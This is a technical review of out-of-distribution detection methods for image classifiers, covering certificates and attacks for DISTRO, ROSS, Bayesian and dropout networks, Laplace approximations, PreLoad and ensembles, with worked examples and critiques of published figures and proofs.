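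The denoiser does not improve the guarantee, because the gate's certificate already allows for a classifier confidence of 1. It does raise the AUC under attack by 19 points on both tasks. For CIFAR-10, the worst-case AUC is between 59.6% and 64.2% for ProoD and between 59.5% and 83.2% for DISTRO.

That gain may be overstated if the attack was too weak. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the randomness of diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective, but they used an attack that Meinke and colleagues had designed for networks without randomness. They also ran a version of AutoAttack meant for random networks to measure accuracy on in-distribution images, but they describe no comparable adjustment in their attack on OOD images. The gain was also much smaller when they retrained the classifiers and gates with 50,000 images from OpenImages as outliers. The adversarial AUC then rose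 from 64.6% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.2% to 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while the guaranteed AUC fell by 3.6 and 8.0 points, respectively.

The denoiser helps more clearly against attacks on the classifier. When AutoAttack altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 2/255, DISTRO classified 73.3% of them correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. At 8/255, DISTRO classified 27.1% correctly.

### An l2 guarantee that is not a worst case

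Franco and colleagues also report a "guaranteed AUC" for l2 balls, computed by smoothing with σ = 0.12 and 10,000 noisy copies, but it does not bound the worst-case AUC. On CIFAR-10 it is 89.0% for DISTRO, 52.4% for ProoD, 46.9% for outlier exposure and 97.2% for ATOM, although the last two have no guarantees in l-infinity balls.

The theorem behind them is sound. If the smoothed network gives its top class a probability p > 1/2, then for every change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) its confidence is at most

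p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

For p = 0.6 this bound is 0.80, and above p = 0.66 it exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. The problem is how the AUC is calculated from it. Each image has its own radius, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 1/2. Images with p ≤ 1/2 get a score of 0, which cannot be an upper bound because it is lower than their confidence before any attack. The same formula is also applied to in-distribution images, although a guarantee should not raise their scores.

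The formula increases with p, and the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The reported figure is therefore the AUC for ranking unaltered images by p, with every p up to 1/2 treated as a tie, and it does not depend on the attacker.

Two of the results show that this can be misleading. ATOM has the highest figure, yet under the same noise the researchers could not certify a correct class for any CIFAR-10 image, because slight changes activate ATOM's extra class for outliers. GOOD80 gets only 16.3% on uniform noise, although its interval certificates guarantee 95.3% there. This is probably because p was a share of votes, not an average confidence. A network that assigns every noisy copy to the same class gets a p close to 1, even if its confidence is only 0.11.

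Franco and colleagues warn against comparing the l2 and l-infinity figures, and suggest requiring a radius of at least √d·ε, where d is the number of pixel values. At σ = 0.12 no image could meet that requirement for ε = 0.01, because even if all 10,000 copies agree, an error probability of 0.1% limits p to 0.9993 and the radius to 0.38, below the required 0.55. A proper l2 guarantee would apply the bound on H to every OOD image at one fixed radius and compare the resulting bounds with the plain smoothed scores of the familiar images.

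The table for the retrained networks contains another figure that cannot be right. It lists a guaranteed AUC of 97.6% for ATOM in l-infinity balls and an adversarial AUC of 62.8%, but the guaranteed AUC is a lower bound on the worst-case AUC and the adversarial AUC is an upper bound, so the first cannot exceed the second.

### ROSS: the median and the spread

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, starts from median smoothing and also uses the spread of the noisy scores. The idea is that a trained network behaves smoothly around familiar images and erratically around OOD ones. ROSS adds noise with σ = 0.1 to 25 copies of the input, scores them with any existing detector, and computes their median S_med and their median absolute deviation m, the typical distance of a score from the median. The final score is

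min(S_95, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S_95) · (1 + λ/m)

with λ = 0.05. S_95 is the threshold that 95% of held-out familiar images exceed. An input below it keeps its median score, and an input above it gets a bonus that grows as the spread shrinks. Take S_95 = 0.60 and a median of 0.80. A spread of 0.05 doubles the part above the threshold, for a total of 1.00, and a spread of 0.01 multiplies it by six, for a total of 1.80. The threshold is there because a network can also be stably unimpressed by an OOD image, and such stability should earn nothing.

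Stoica and colleagues attacked either the familiar images, to lower their scores, or the OOD images, to raise theirs. The AUCs below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets. The detector fDBD estimates how far an input's features lie from the decision boundaries between classes. PRO improves an existing detector by searching for a small change to the input that lowers its score, which tends to drop further for OOD inputs than for familiar ones.

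| Detector | Familiar attacked, 2/255 | OOD attacked, 2/255 | Familiar attacked, 8/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 68.4% | 57.8% | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| ROSS with confidence | 77.7% | 77.7% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| fDBD | 76.2% | 69.5% | 35.5% | 17.9% |
| PRO with fDBD | 82.7% | 74.9% | 54.1% | 19.6% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0% | 81.0% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

PRO performs fairly well when the attacker lowers scores but badly when the attacker raises them, while ROSS performs about equally well in both directions. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, ROSS with fDBD reaches 42.6% and 44.7% in the two directions, compared with about 11% in each for fDBD alone. This robustness is still modest in practice. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, 82.0% of attacked OOD images get past the best version of ROSS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

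The noise also worsens detection on unaltered images. With GEN, a score based on the entropy of the prediction, the AUC on these images fell from 91.2% at σ = 0.025 to 84.7% at 0.1 and 58.8% at 0.25. Under an attack on the OOD images at 8/255, the AUCs for the same three settings were 18.9%, 54.3% and 50.5%. A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, so the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

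The spread may contribute little. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images with GEN, adding it to the median raised the AUC from 83.7% to 84.7% and lowered the false positive rate from 53.8% to 45.8%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the AUC changed by less than 0.1 points. Used alone to rank images, the spread had an AUC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, so on the two harder tasks the OOD images tended to be more stable, contrary to the idea behind the method. The median might account for most of the robustness, but the tables of attack results do not include the median alone.

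### Tested robustness, without a certificate

ROSS has no certificate, although the method it builds on can provide one. Bounding its full score would require both an upper bound on the median and a lower bound on the spread, and the score grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

Even the median could be certified only within a very small radius. With 25 noisy copies, the best available upper bound on any percentile is the highest of the 25 scores. At an error probability of 0.1%, this bound holds for percentiles up to the 76th, which corresponds to an l2 radius of 0.07. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest l-infinity ball inside that l2 ball has a radius of 0.0013, a third of 1/255, while the tests used radii of 2/255 to 8/255. More copies would not close the gap, because an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 reaches an l2 distance of 1.74, more than 17 times the standard deviation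 of the noise.

The evidence for ROSS's robustness thus comes from attacks, and the main ones did not differentiate through the noise. They took 40 PGD steps along the gradient of the underlying score at the image itself. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues also attacked the full ROSS score on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, averaging gradients over five noisy copies. The AUC was about 3 points higher under this attack than under the main one. They conclude that the simpler attack is often optimal at this noise level, citing earlier work in which averaging helped only when σ was at least 0.5. They also report that attacks without gradients could not reliably lower the results.

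When an attack on the exact score does worse than an attack on a substitute, its search has probably failed, because a good enough search should do at least as well. The cause may be that five copies give a very noisy gradient. A fairer test would use more copies and more steps, and start from the images that the simpler attack found. Computing the score without gradients also does not stop an attacker from using them, although Stoica and colleagues suggest that ROSS resists gradient attacks for this reason.

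The ImageNet experiments with ROSS use a ResNet-50, but only on unaltered images. DISTRO's experiments and the certificates for Dirichlet models use CIFAR images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller inputs. Among all these detectors, ProoD still has guarantees in the largest setting, Restricted ImageNet with a ResNet-50 behind the gate. Smoothing has certified ImageNet classifiers since 2019, so network size does not limit it here.

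### Verifying networks that are random themselves

Some detectors are randomized. A Bayesian network draws its weights from a distribution, and Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units. The confidence is then the largest class probability after averaging over many draws. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri et al., 2021) certifies this average for l-infinity balls, without sampling error.

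Ordinary interval bounds are loose here because they must allow for the worst dropout draw rather than the average over draws. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, dropout multiplies it by 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the score is half the result. The result can be as high as 1.2, so the interval upper bound on the score is 0.6, but the average score is x/2, which is at most 0.3.

The remedy is to split the network after a layer, with random values X, and to choose some function λ. Adding and subtracting λ(X) leaves the average score unchanged, so

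average score ≤ max over inputs of E[λ(X)] + max over X of (E[score given X] − λ(X))

In the example, λ(X) = X/2 makes the first term 0.3 and the second 0, so the bound is exact. Every choice of λ gives a valid bound. The best choice is always the average score given X, but computing with that function is intractable for a real network. For random networks, Berrada and colleagues therefore use a linear λ at each split and adjust its coefficients by gradient descent to make the bound as low as they can.

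They tested networks that nobody had trained to be verifiable. The first four rows use MNIST digits against the handwritten characters of EMNIST, and the last uses CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100:

| Network | l-infinity radius | Guaranteed AUC, interval-type bounds | Guaranteed AUC, new method | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, two hidden layers | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, two hidden layers | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
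| LeNet with dropout | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| LeNet with dropout | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-64 with dropout | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The new method gives guarantees where the older bounds give none, but the gap between these guarantees and the attack results is wide. Part of the gap may be due to weak attacks. For the Bayesian network, the adversarial AUC is higher at radius 0.05 than at 0.01. The true worst-case AUC cannot rise with the radius, so the attack at 0.05 must have missed images that the attack at 0.01 found.

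The CIFAR-10 result holds for changes of at most 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. GOOD80 guarantees 42.3% on the same pair of datasets at ten times that radius. VGG-64 has only half a million parameters, and verifying one image typically took seven minutes.

Berrada and colleagues also verified a digit classifier trained with the method of Hein and colleagues, who introduced ACET. Against the worst change of up to 0.04 in each pixel value, interval-type bounds guaranteed an AUC of 5.4%. They then replaced the attacker with random noise that was independent in each pixel, centred on zero and still confined to ±0.04. Adding an exponential term to λ at the input layer to capture the shape of the noise raised the guarantee to 23.2%. They assumed only that the noise was no more spread out than a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, but noise within ±0.04 also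 meets this condition with 0.04 in place of 0.1, so a tighter bound was available. With either value, the guarantee covers sensor noise and similar accidents but not deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not choose each pixel at random.

The method also requires every value in the network to be bounded, which Gaussian weights are not. Berrada and colleagues therefore truncate the weight distributions at three standard deviations, and their certificates apply to the truncated network.

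## What Bayesian weights guarantee far from the data

A Bayesian ReLU network averages its predictions over a probability distribution on its weights, which also lowers its confidence far from the training data. Ordinary training picks one value for each weight, although many slightly different values would fit the data about as well. These alternatives produce similar logits near the data, but the differences between them grow with distance along a ray. Networks that classify every training image the same way can therefore end up with confidence near 1 in different classes, and averaging their predictions gives a lower confidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves for two classes that Gaussian weights keep the limiting confidence below 1, even if only the last layer is random.

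### Why the confidence levels off

With two classes, a single logit f is enough. The probability of the first class is logistic(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and the confidence is logistic(|f|). Let φ(x) be the values in the last hidden layer, and let the output weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The logit at x is then Gaussian too, with

mean m = μᵀφ and variance v = φᵀΣφ

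The average of the logistic function over a Gaussian has no closed formula. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore use the probit approximation, which replaces logistic(a) with Φ(√(π/8)·a), where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The average of Φ does have a closed formula, and converting it back gives

averaged probability ≈ logistic(z), where z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

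The variance shrinks the logit but cannot change its sign, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

Now follow an input x outward to βx. In the last linear region along the ray, the features have the form βu + c, with fixed vectors u and c. The mean of the logit grows in proportion to β, and so does its standard deviation. The β cancels:

z → μᵀu / √(π/8 · uᵀΣu)

The numerator is at most ‖μ‖·‖u‖ in size, and uᵀΣu is at least λ‖u‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The length of u cancels as well, which leaves the last-layer bound, Theorem 2.4:

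limit of the confidence ≤ logistic(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

This holds for every input, whereas the overconfidence theorem of Hein and colleagues holds for almost every input.

### One weight on a growing feature

Suppose the network has one feature of size t and one output weight with mean 1 and variance 1. With the weight fixed at 1, the confidence is 0.99995 at t = 10 and tends to 1 as t grows. With the random weight, the approximation gives a confidence of 0.70 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 10, and its limit is logistic(√(8/π)) ≈ 0.83.

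In this case, as t grows, the network's probability for the first class tends to 1 if the weight is positive and to 0 if it is negative. The average over draws therefore tends to the probability that the weight is positive, which is Φ(1) = 0.84. Each draw is still overconfident, and the average is moderate only because some draws have negative weights and predict the second class.

If the variance shrinks, fewer draws disagree and the limit returns towards 1:

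| Variance of the weight | Limit, approximation | Limit, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 0.04 | 0.9997 | above 0.999999 |

All five rows satisfy the theorem. Depending on the covariance matrix, a value below 1 can be 0.69 or so close to 1 that no detector could distinguish the two.

### Where the covariance comes from

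The Laplace approximation turns a trained network into a Bayesian one without retraining it. It takes the trained weights as the mean and computes the covariance from the curvature of the loss:

Σ = (H + I/s²)⁻¹

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over the training examples, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance of a Gaussian prior on the weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight closely and its variance is small. A weight that barely affects the loss keeps most of its prior variance.

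In the one-weight example, a curvature of 3 and a prior variance of 1 give a variance of 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25 and a limit of 0.96. Even an infinitely wide prior only raises the variance to 1/3, which lowers the limit to 0.94. More data can weaken the guarantee. With ten times as many similar training examples, the curvature would be about 30, and if the mean stayed at 1, a prior variance of 1 would give a limit of 0.9999.

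A wide prior also lowers confidence on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues chose s² to keep the likelihood high on held-out familiar images and the confidence low on uniform noise. The method therefore uses outliers, but only to set the single number s².

Restricting the Laplace approximation to the last layer makes it fast to compute. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-152 has 2,048 features, so with two classes H is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with the last-layer approximation, 1.2 seconds with the plain network, and 151 seconds with a Laplace approximation over all layers.

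### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The proof covers two classes and Gaussian weights, and it uses the probit approximation instead of the true average. For a random last layer, the approximation matters little, because the exact limit when μᵀu is positive is Φ(μᵀu / √(uᵀΣu)), which is also below 1.

A companion result, Theorem 2.3, covers networks in which all the weights are random. It replaces the network with a linear function of its weights. Its bound divides by the smallest singular value of a matrix that describes how the slope of the logit depends on the weights. If that value is zero, the bound is 1 and therefore trivial.

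Neither theorem guarantees that the confidence becomes uniform or gives the distance at which it settles. If the network has no offsets, the confidence rises towards its limit within the last linear region along a ray, so the farthest inputs in that region get the highest confidence.

The last-layer bound also gives no useful certificate in a perturbation ball. It holds for any feature vector, so it applies to every input, including attacked inputs and familiar images. Because the bound exceeds the confidence of every familiar image, a guaranteed AUC computed from it would be 0. A useful certificate for a Bayesian network needs a separate calculation for each input, such as the one Berrada and colleagues developed.

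### Measured confidence on far-away noise

Kristiadi and colleagues first tested pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, using uniform noise images multiplied by 100 as OOD inputs. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the last-layer Laplace approximation lowered average confidence on this noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. The AUC rose from 11.3% to 99.5%. Average confidence on familiar images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

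The paper has no theorem for more than two classes, so it tests that case by drawing random weights, averaging the softmax outputs and measuring the result. The AUCs below are for noise multiplied by 2,000. The diagonal version covers all layers but ignores correlations between weights, while the Kronecker-factored version keeps a simplified form of the correlations within each layer.

| Task | Plain network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
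|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 9.6% | 53.7% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9% | 100.0% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| SVHN | 11.9% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.8% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

The version that needs the least computation did best on three tasks but failed on MNIST, where its average confidence on the noise was 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance may have been too small there, as in the bottom row of the one-weight table. They overlook this failure when they remark that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data.

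On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version's average confidence on the noise was 17.4%, nearly as low as the experiment allowed. Far from the data, each draw of the weights gives nearly all the probability to one class. The experiment used 100 draws, and if each draw's class were random among the ten, the most common class would still receive about 15% of the probability on average.

Gains on ordinary OOD images were small. With CIFAR-10 as the task, the last-layer version raised the AUC from 95.8% to 96.4% on house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% on LSUN scenes.

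### Attacks on the Laplace approximation

An appendix to the same paper tests these detectors on attacked noise. The researchers ran PGD for 40 steps in l-infinity balls of radius 0.3 around uniform noise images and kept the results within the valid pixel range. They also attacked the noise multiplied by 2,000, without that restriction. The AUCs for the last-layer version were:

| Task | Attacked noise, valid images | Attacked noise, far away |
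|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 32.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 99.9% |

The attack targeted the plain network's confidence. Attacking the Bayesian network's averaged confidence instead could lower the first column further. The Kronecker-factored version did better on MNIST, with 69.2% on valid images, but reached at most 9.6% on the other tasks.

The second column gives little information about robustness. After multiplication by 2,000, most pixel values are in the hundreds or thousands, so a change of 0.3 hardly matters. The AUCs are almost the same as without an attack.

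Kristiadi and colleagues also added the last-layer Laplace approximation to networks trained in other ways, which improved detection of far-away noise but barely changed detection of attacked noise. On CIFAR-10, an ACET network's AUC rose from 0.0% to 100.0% on far-away noise and from 83.1% to 83.2% on attacked noise. For a network trained with outlier exposure, the AUC rose from 6.5% to 93.6% on far-away noise and stayed at 2.4% on attacked noise.

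### Adding infinitely many features

The confidence levels off above 1/K because the mean and standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. For it to fall to 1/K, the standard deviation has to grow faster. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) make it grow faster by adding a random function to each logit.

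Imagine ReLU units relu(x − c) at evenly spaced positions c along the positive number line, each with a small random output weight of mean zero. At a point x, every unit with c < x is on and contributes (x − c)² to the variance. As the units become infinitely dense, the sum becomes an integral:

variance at x = τ² · (integral of (x − c)² from c = 0 to c = x) = τ²x³/3

where τ² sets the scale. A moving input keeps passing new units, so the variance grows with the cube of the distance. A finite network runs out of units to pass, and its variance can only grow with the square. Mirrored units cover the negative numbers, and for images the method averages the variances over all the pixel values. No one has to build the units, because the formula gives the variance directly and a prediction only has to draw noise of that size.

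In the one-weight example, let the added variance be 0.01t³, so that the total is t² + 0.01t³:

| Size of the feature t | Confidence, random weight only | Confidence with added variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 | 0.504 |

The effective logit z eventually shrinks like 1/√t, so the confidence does reach the ideal 0.5 in the limit, but slowly.

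The theorem covers any number of classes K. The probability of each class tends to 1/K along the ray through any nonzero input. The proof again linearizes the network in its weights and uses a version of the probit approximation, but the conclusion does not depend on either. Far enough along the ray, the added noise is much larger than the network's logits. Since the noise is independent and equally strong for every class, each class is equally likely to have the largest logit in a random draw.

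With a finite number of draws, the measured confidence stays above 1/K. The researchers multiplied uniform noise by 2,000 and used ten draws. For house numbers, average confidence fell from 63.4% to 27.5% with a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, and from 50.2% to 27.5% with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the network's weights from late in training. If each of ten draws picks one of ten classes at random, the most frequently picked class gets 27.5% of the picks on average, so the remaining gap to 1/K, here 10%, seems to come from the small number of draws.

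### Uncertainty on ordinary images

By design, the added variance is negligible near the origin, where Kristiadi and colleagues place the training data, so the basic version preserves predictions on familiar images but also hardly affects those on unfamiliar photographs. They therefore add the same kind of variance to the hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training data than it does in pixel space. They tune one variance scale per layer on held-out images and, optionally, on artificial noise.

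The table gives the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, with scales tuned on noise:

| Task | OOD images | Last-layer Laplace | With infinite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 19.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Letters | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 34.7% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 79.7% |

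The extension helps most with images that look nothing like those in the task and very little with similar ones. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.3% with or without the added features, but adding them raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.8 to 12.5 points. Tuning without noise kept the gap at 3.6 points but lost most of the improvement in detection on CIFAR-10.

Tuning on photographs doesn't reliably help either. Replacing the noise with small ImageNet pictures raised the average share of OOD images that passed from 24.2% to 39.5% on CIFAR-10, although the share fell slightly on CIFAR-100. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale per layer cannot give high variance to outliers and low variance to nearby familiar images.

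### An extra class instead of random weights

PreLoad, which adds an extra logit that grows with the squares of the features, has a related guarantee with fixed weights and a single pass through the network. Far from the data, it puts all the probability on the extra class, which serves as the rejection, instead of spreading it evenly over the classes.

The proof by Rashid and colleagues assumes that no two rows are identical. This will often fail in real ReLU layers, because any two units that are off have identical rows of zeros. But the proof needs only one feature to grow along the ray, much like the proof for ProoD's gate. If no feature grows, all the logits stay bounded, and a weaker theorem in the same paper, which does not require ReLU units, still guarantees that the probability of each ordinary class stays below 1.

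Rashid and colleagues compared PreLoad with an ordinary "none of these" class, which lacks the squares, trained on the same outliers. They tested both on noise multiplied by 10,000 and on noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. PreLoad accepted none of either on any of five tasks. On MNIST, the ordinary class accepted none of the multiplied noise but 99.9% of the moved noise. On CIFAR-10, it accepted an average of 20% of the multiplied noise and 40% of the moved noise over five runs. The reported error bars are consistent with all-or-nothing results, in which one run accepted all the multiplied noise and two accepted all the moved noise. Without the squares, whether a detector accepts noise far from the data seems to depend on chance in training.

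The squares also do little harm to detection of ordinary OOD images. On CIFAR-100, PreLoad missed 25.9% of these images on average, compared with 27.5% for the ordinary extra class and 60.2% for outlier exposure. On MNIST, PreLoad missed 6.6% and the ordinary extra class missed 3.3%.

The two repairs ask for different things:

| | Infinite features | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction far away | 1/K for every class | The extra class |
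| Directions covered | All | Almost all, if a feature grows |
| Training | None beyond the Bayesian network | From scratch or fine-tuning |
| Outliers | Optional, to tune one number per layer | 300,000 images |
| Prediction cost | Many draws | One pass |

Rashid and colleagues describe detection of nearby OOD data as an afterthought in the infinite-feature method, and the published results are consistent with that. With CIFAR-10 as the task and the usual 95% threshold, PreLoad accepted 0.4% of house numbers and 27.3% of CIFAR-100 images, while the infinite-feature method accepted 23.3% and 54.7%. But the networks differed, and PreLoad had trained on real outlier images. Outlier exposure with the same images accepted 2.7% and 33.4%, so training on outliers probably explains most of the difference.

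Neither repair comes with a proof of robustness within a perturbation ball. The variance that the infinite-feature method adds in pixel space is tiny wherever valid images lie, so a change of 0.01 per pixel barely affects it. The variance added in the hidden layers may change more, but an attacker can search for an image whose hidden values resemble those of in-distribution images. PreLoad's extra logit is large only when the features are large or training has made it large, and an attack can try to lower it. Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarial examples to future work.

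## Why ensembles and dropout are not covered

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout also average the predictions of several networks, but they lack the guarantee that Gaussian weights provide. Far from the data, every network may predict the same class with certainty. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies what happens when one feature of the input grows without limit, as when a faulty monitor records a heart rate of 80,000 instead of 80. It proves that four common detection scores then approach fixed values, and concludes that these methods cannot reliably detect such inputs. The theorem is correct, although one step of the published proof is not. The conclusion also requires a premise that generally holds for single networks but only sometimes for ensembles.

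### Four scores

Suppose that B networks assign class probabilities to an input. Write p_k^(b) for the probability that network b gives class k, and P_k for the average of p_k^(b) over the networks. The networks can be the members of an ensemble, one network under B random dropout masks, or B draws from a distribution on the weights. The four scores are:

maximum probability = max over k of P_k

class variance = (1/K) · sum over k of [average over b of (p_k^(b))² − P_k²]

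predictive entropy = −(sum over k of P_k · log P_k)

mutual information = predictive entropy − average over b of the entropy of network b's own prediction

Maximum probability is the confidence of the averaged prediction. A high value marks an input as familiar, whereas a high value of any of the other three scores marks it as OOD. Class variance and mutual information measure how much the networks disagree, so both are 0 for a single network.

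Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Ulmer and Cinà reverse this in one sentence, but their formula is right. Ulmer's thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), corrects the sentence.

### One growing feature

Multiplying feature d of an input x by a growing factor α, with the other features fixed, moves the input along a line parallel to axis d. The overconfidence theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns rays from the origin, so it does not cover this case.

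The proof by Ulmer and Cinà begins in the same way, with an input that ends up in a single linear region. If V is the network's matrix there, the logit of class k is

f_k = α·s_k + c_k, where s_k = v_kd·x_d

Here v_kd is the entry of V in row k and column d, and c_k is the sum of the offset and the contributions of the other features. Ulmer and Cinà assume that V has no zero entries, so every logit tends to plus or minus infinity.

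They then examine how sensitive the output still is to the input. The derivative of the softmax probability p_k with respect to the logit f_l is −p_k·p_l when l ≠ k and p_k·(1 − p_k) when l = k. As one class's probability tends to 1, all these derivatives tend to 0. By the chain rule, the gradient of each class probability with respect to the input is a sum of these derivatives multiplied by entries of V. Those entries are constant within the region, so the gradient also tends to 0.

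In an ensemble, each network has its own regions and matrix, and the assumption must hold for all of them. The gradient of the averaged probability is the average of the networks' gradients, so it vanishes too. The gradients of class variance, entropy and mutual information are sums of terms that each contain one of these vanishing gradients as a factor. The entropy gradient also contains the factor 1 + log P_k, which grows without limit in magnitude as P_k tends to 0. The published proof does not account for this growth, but the result still holds because the logarithm grows only linearly in α, while the gradient it multiplies shrinks exponentially.

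### The condition on zero entries

The middle step has a gap. The lemma behind it lets one logit go to infinity as though the others stayed put, but all the logits move together, and two of them can keep the same distance. Consider a network with two inputs and the logits

f_1 = relu(x_1 + x_2) and f_2 = relu(x_1 − x_2)

Let x_1 grow while x_2 stays at 0.5. Once x_1 exceeds 0.5, both units are on and the rows of V are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with no zero entries. Both logits tend to infinity, but they always differ by 2·x_2 = 1, so the probability of the first class stays at about 0.73. The gradient of that probability in x_2 also stays constant as x_1 grows, at 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.39.

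The score in this example still converges, and a simpler argument shows that it must. As α grows in the softmax of f_k = α·s_k + c_k, all the probability goes to the classes tied for the largest rate s_k, in proportion to exp(c_k), and the probability of every other class tends to 0. This limit exists whether or not V contains zeros. The four scores are continuous functions of the networks' probabilities, so they converge too, and the theorem needs no condition on V.

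A vanishing gradient would not have been enough to prove convergence. For example, the slope of sin(log α) tends to 0 as α grows, but the function keeps oscillating between −1 and 1.

Certainty in one class does need a condition. Ulmer and Cinà prove in a separate proposition that a single class gets all the probability if column d of V also has no duplicate entries. It is enough that no two classes tie for the largest rate, as with rays from the origin. The condition on zeros is the right one for a two-class network with only one logit, where the probability tends to 0 or 1 exactly when that logit's rate is nonzero. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* restates the results with the original condition.

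### A vote among five networks

If each network comes to assign probability 1 to a single class, the average probability of a class is the share of networks that predict it. The table gives the four scores for five networks and two classes, with entropies in nats.

| Networks' predictions | Maximum probability | Class variance | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five certain of the same class | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
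| Certain, split 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Certain, split 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All five give 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

With a 3–2 split, each network's own entropy is 0, so the whole 0.67 nats is mutual information. The last row has the same averaged prediction, but the networks agree that the input is ambiguous. Maximum probability and entropy are computed from that average and are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires class variance or mutual information.

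If all five networks vote for the same class, all four scores take the values they would have for a familiar input that every network classifies with complete certainty, so no score can separate the two. If each network picked one of two classes at random and independently, all five would agree one time in 16. Networks trained on the same data are unlikely to be that independent. If each has a 90% chance of choosing the first class, all five agree 59% of the time. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how five networks that predict a number may also agree by chance far from the data, and calls this uncertainty collapse.

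The number of networks also limits how uncertain the average can be. With ten classes, the average of five fully confident networks has a maximum probability of at least 0.2, even if each network picks a different class, while the ideal is 0.1.

Dropout works the same way, with random masks in place of separately trained networks. A network with N units that can be dropped has at most 2^N masks, and the method does not ensure that any of them produce a vote for another class. Implementations usually draw new masks for every input, so the measured score fluctuates around its limit even after the underlying vote share has settled.

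### Infinitely many voters

Ulmer and Cinà's theorem is compatible with the result of Kristiadi and colleagues that Gaussian weights keep the limiting confidence below 1. The theorem covers any finite set of draws from the Gaussian, because each draw is an ordinary ReLU network, but Kristiadi and colleagues average over the whole Gaussian, which is equivalent to an ensemble with infinitely many members.

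In the earlier example of a single output weight with mean 1 and variance 1, the exact limit of 0.84 is the share of weight draws that predict the first class. This share cannot reach 1 because a Gaussian gives negative weights some probability, whatever its mean. With an ensemble or a set of dropout masks, the share can reach 1 because every member or mask can predict the first class.

The guarantee for Gaussian weights holds for the average over the whole distribution, but it can fail for the average of a small sample. In this example, five draws all predict the same class 42% of the time, and the measured confidence is then 1. Ulmer and Cinà list Gaussian weights among the possible remedies, although their theorem also applies to Gaussian weights. The theorem does not apply to the later extension by Kristiadi and colleagues, because the random function that the extension adds to each logit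 has infinitely many pieces.

### When a fixed score is a failure

Ulmer and Cinà's claim that models covered by the theorem "cannot be used to reliably detect OOD" does not follow from the theorem alone. They argue that the score stops changing, whereas a reliable detector should become more and more uncertain as an input moves away from the data. But confidence cannot fall below 1/K and entropy cannot rise above log K, so even an ideal detector's uncertainty would eventually level off. The confidence of RBF networks and CCU levels off at 1/K, the best possible result.

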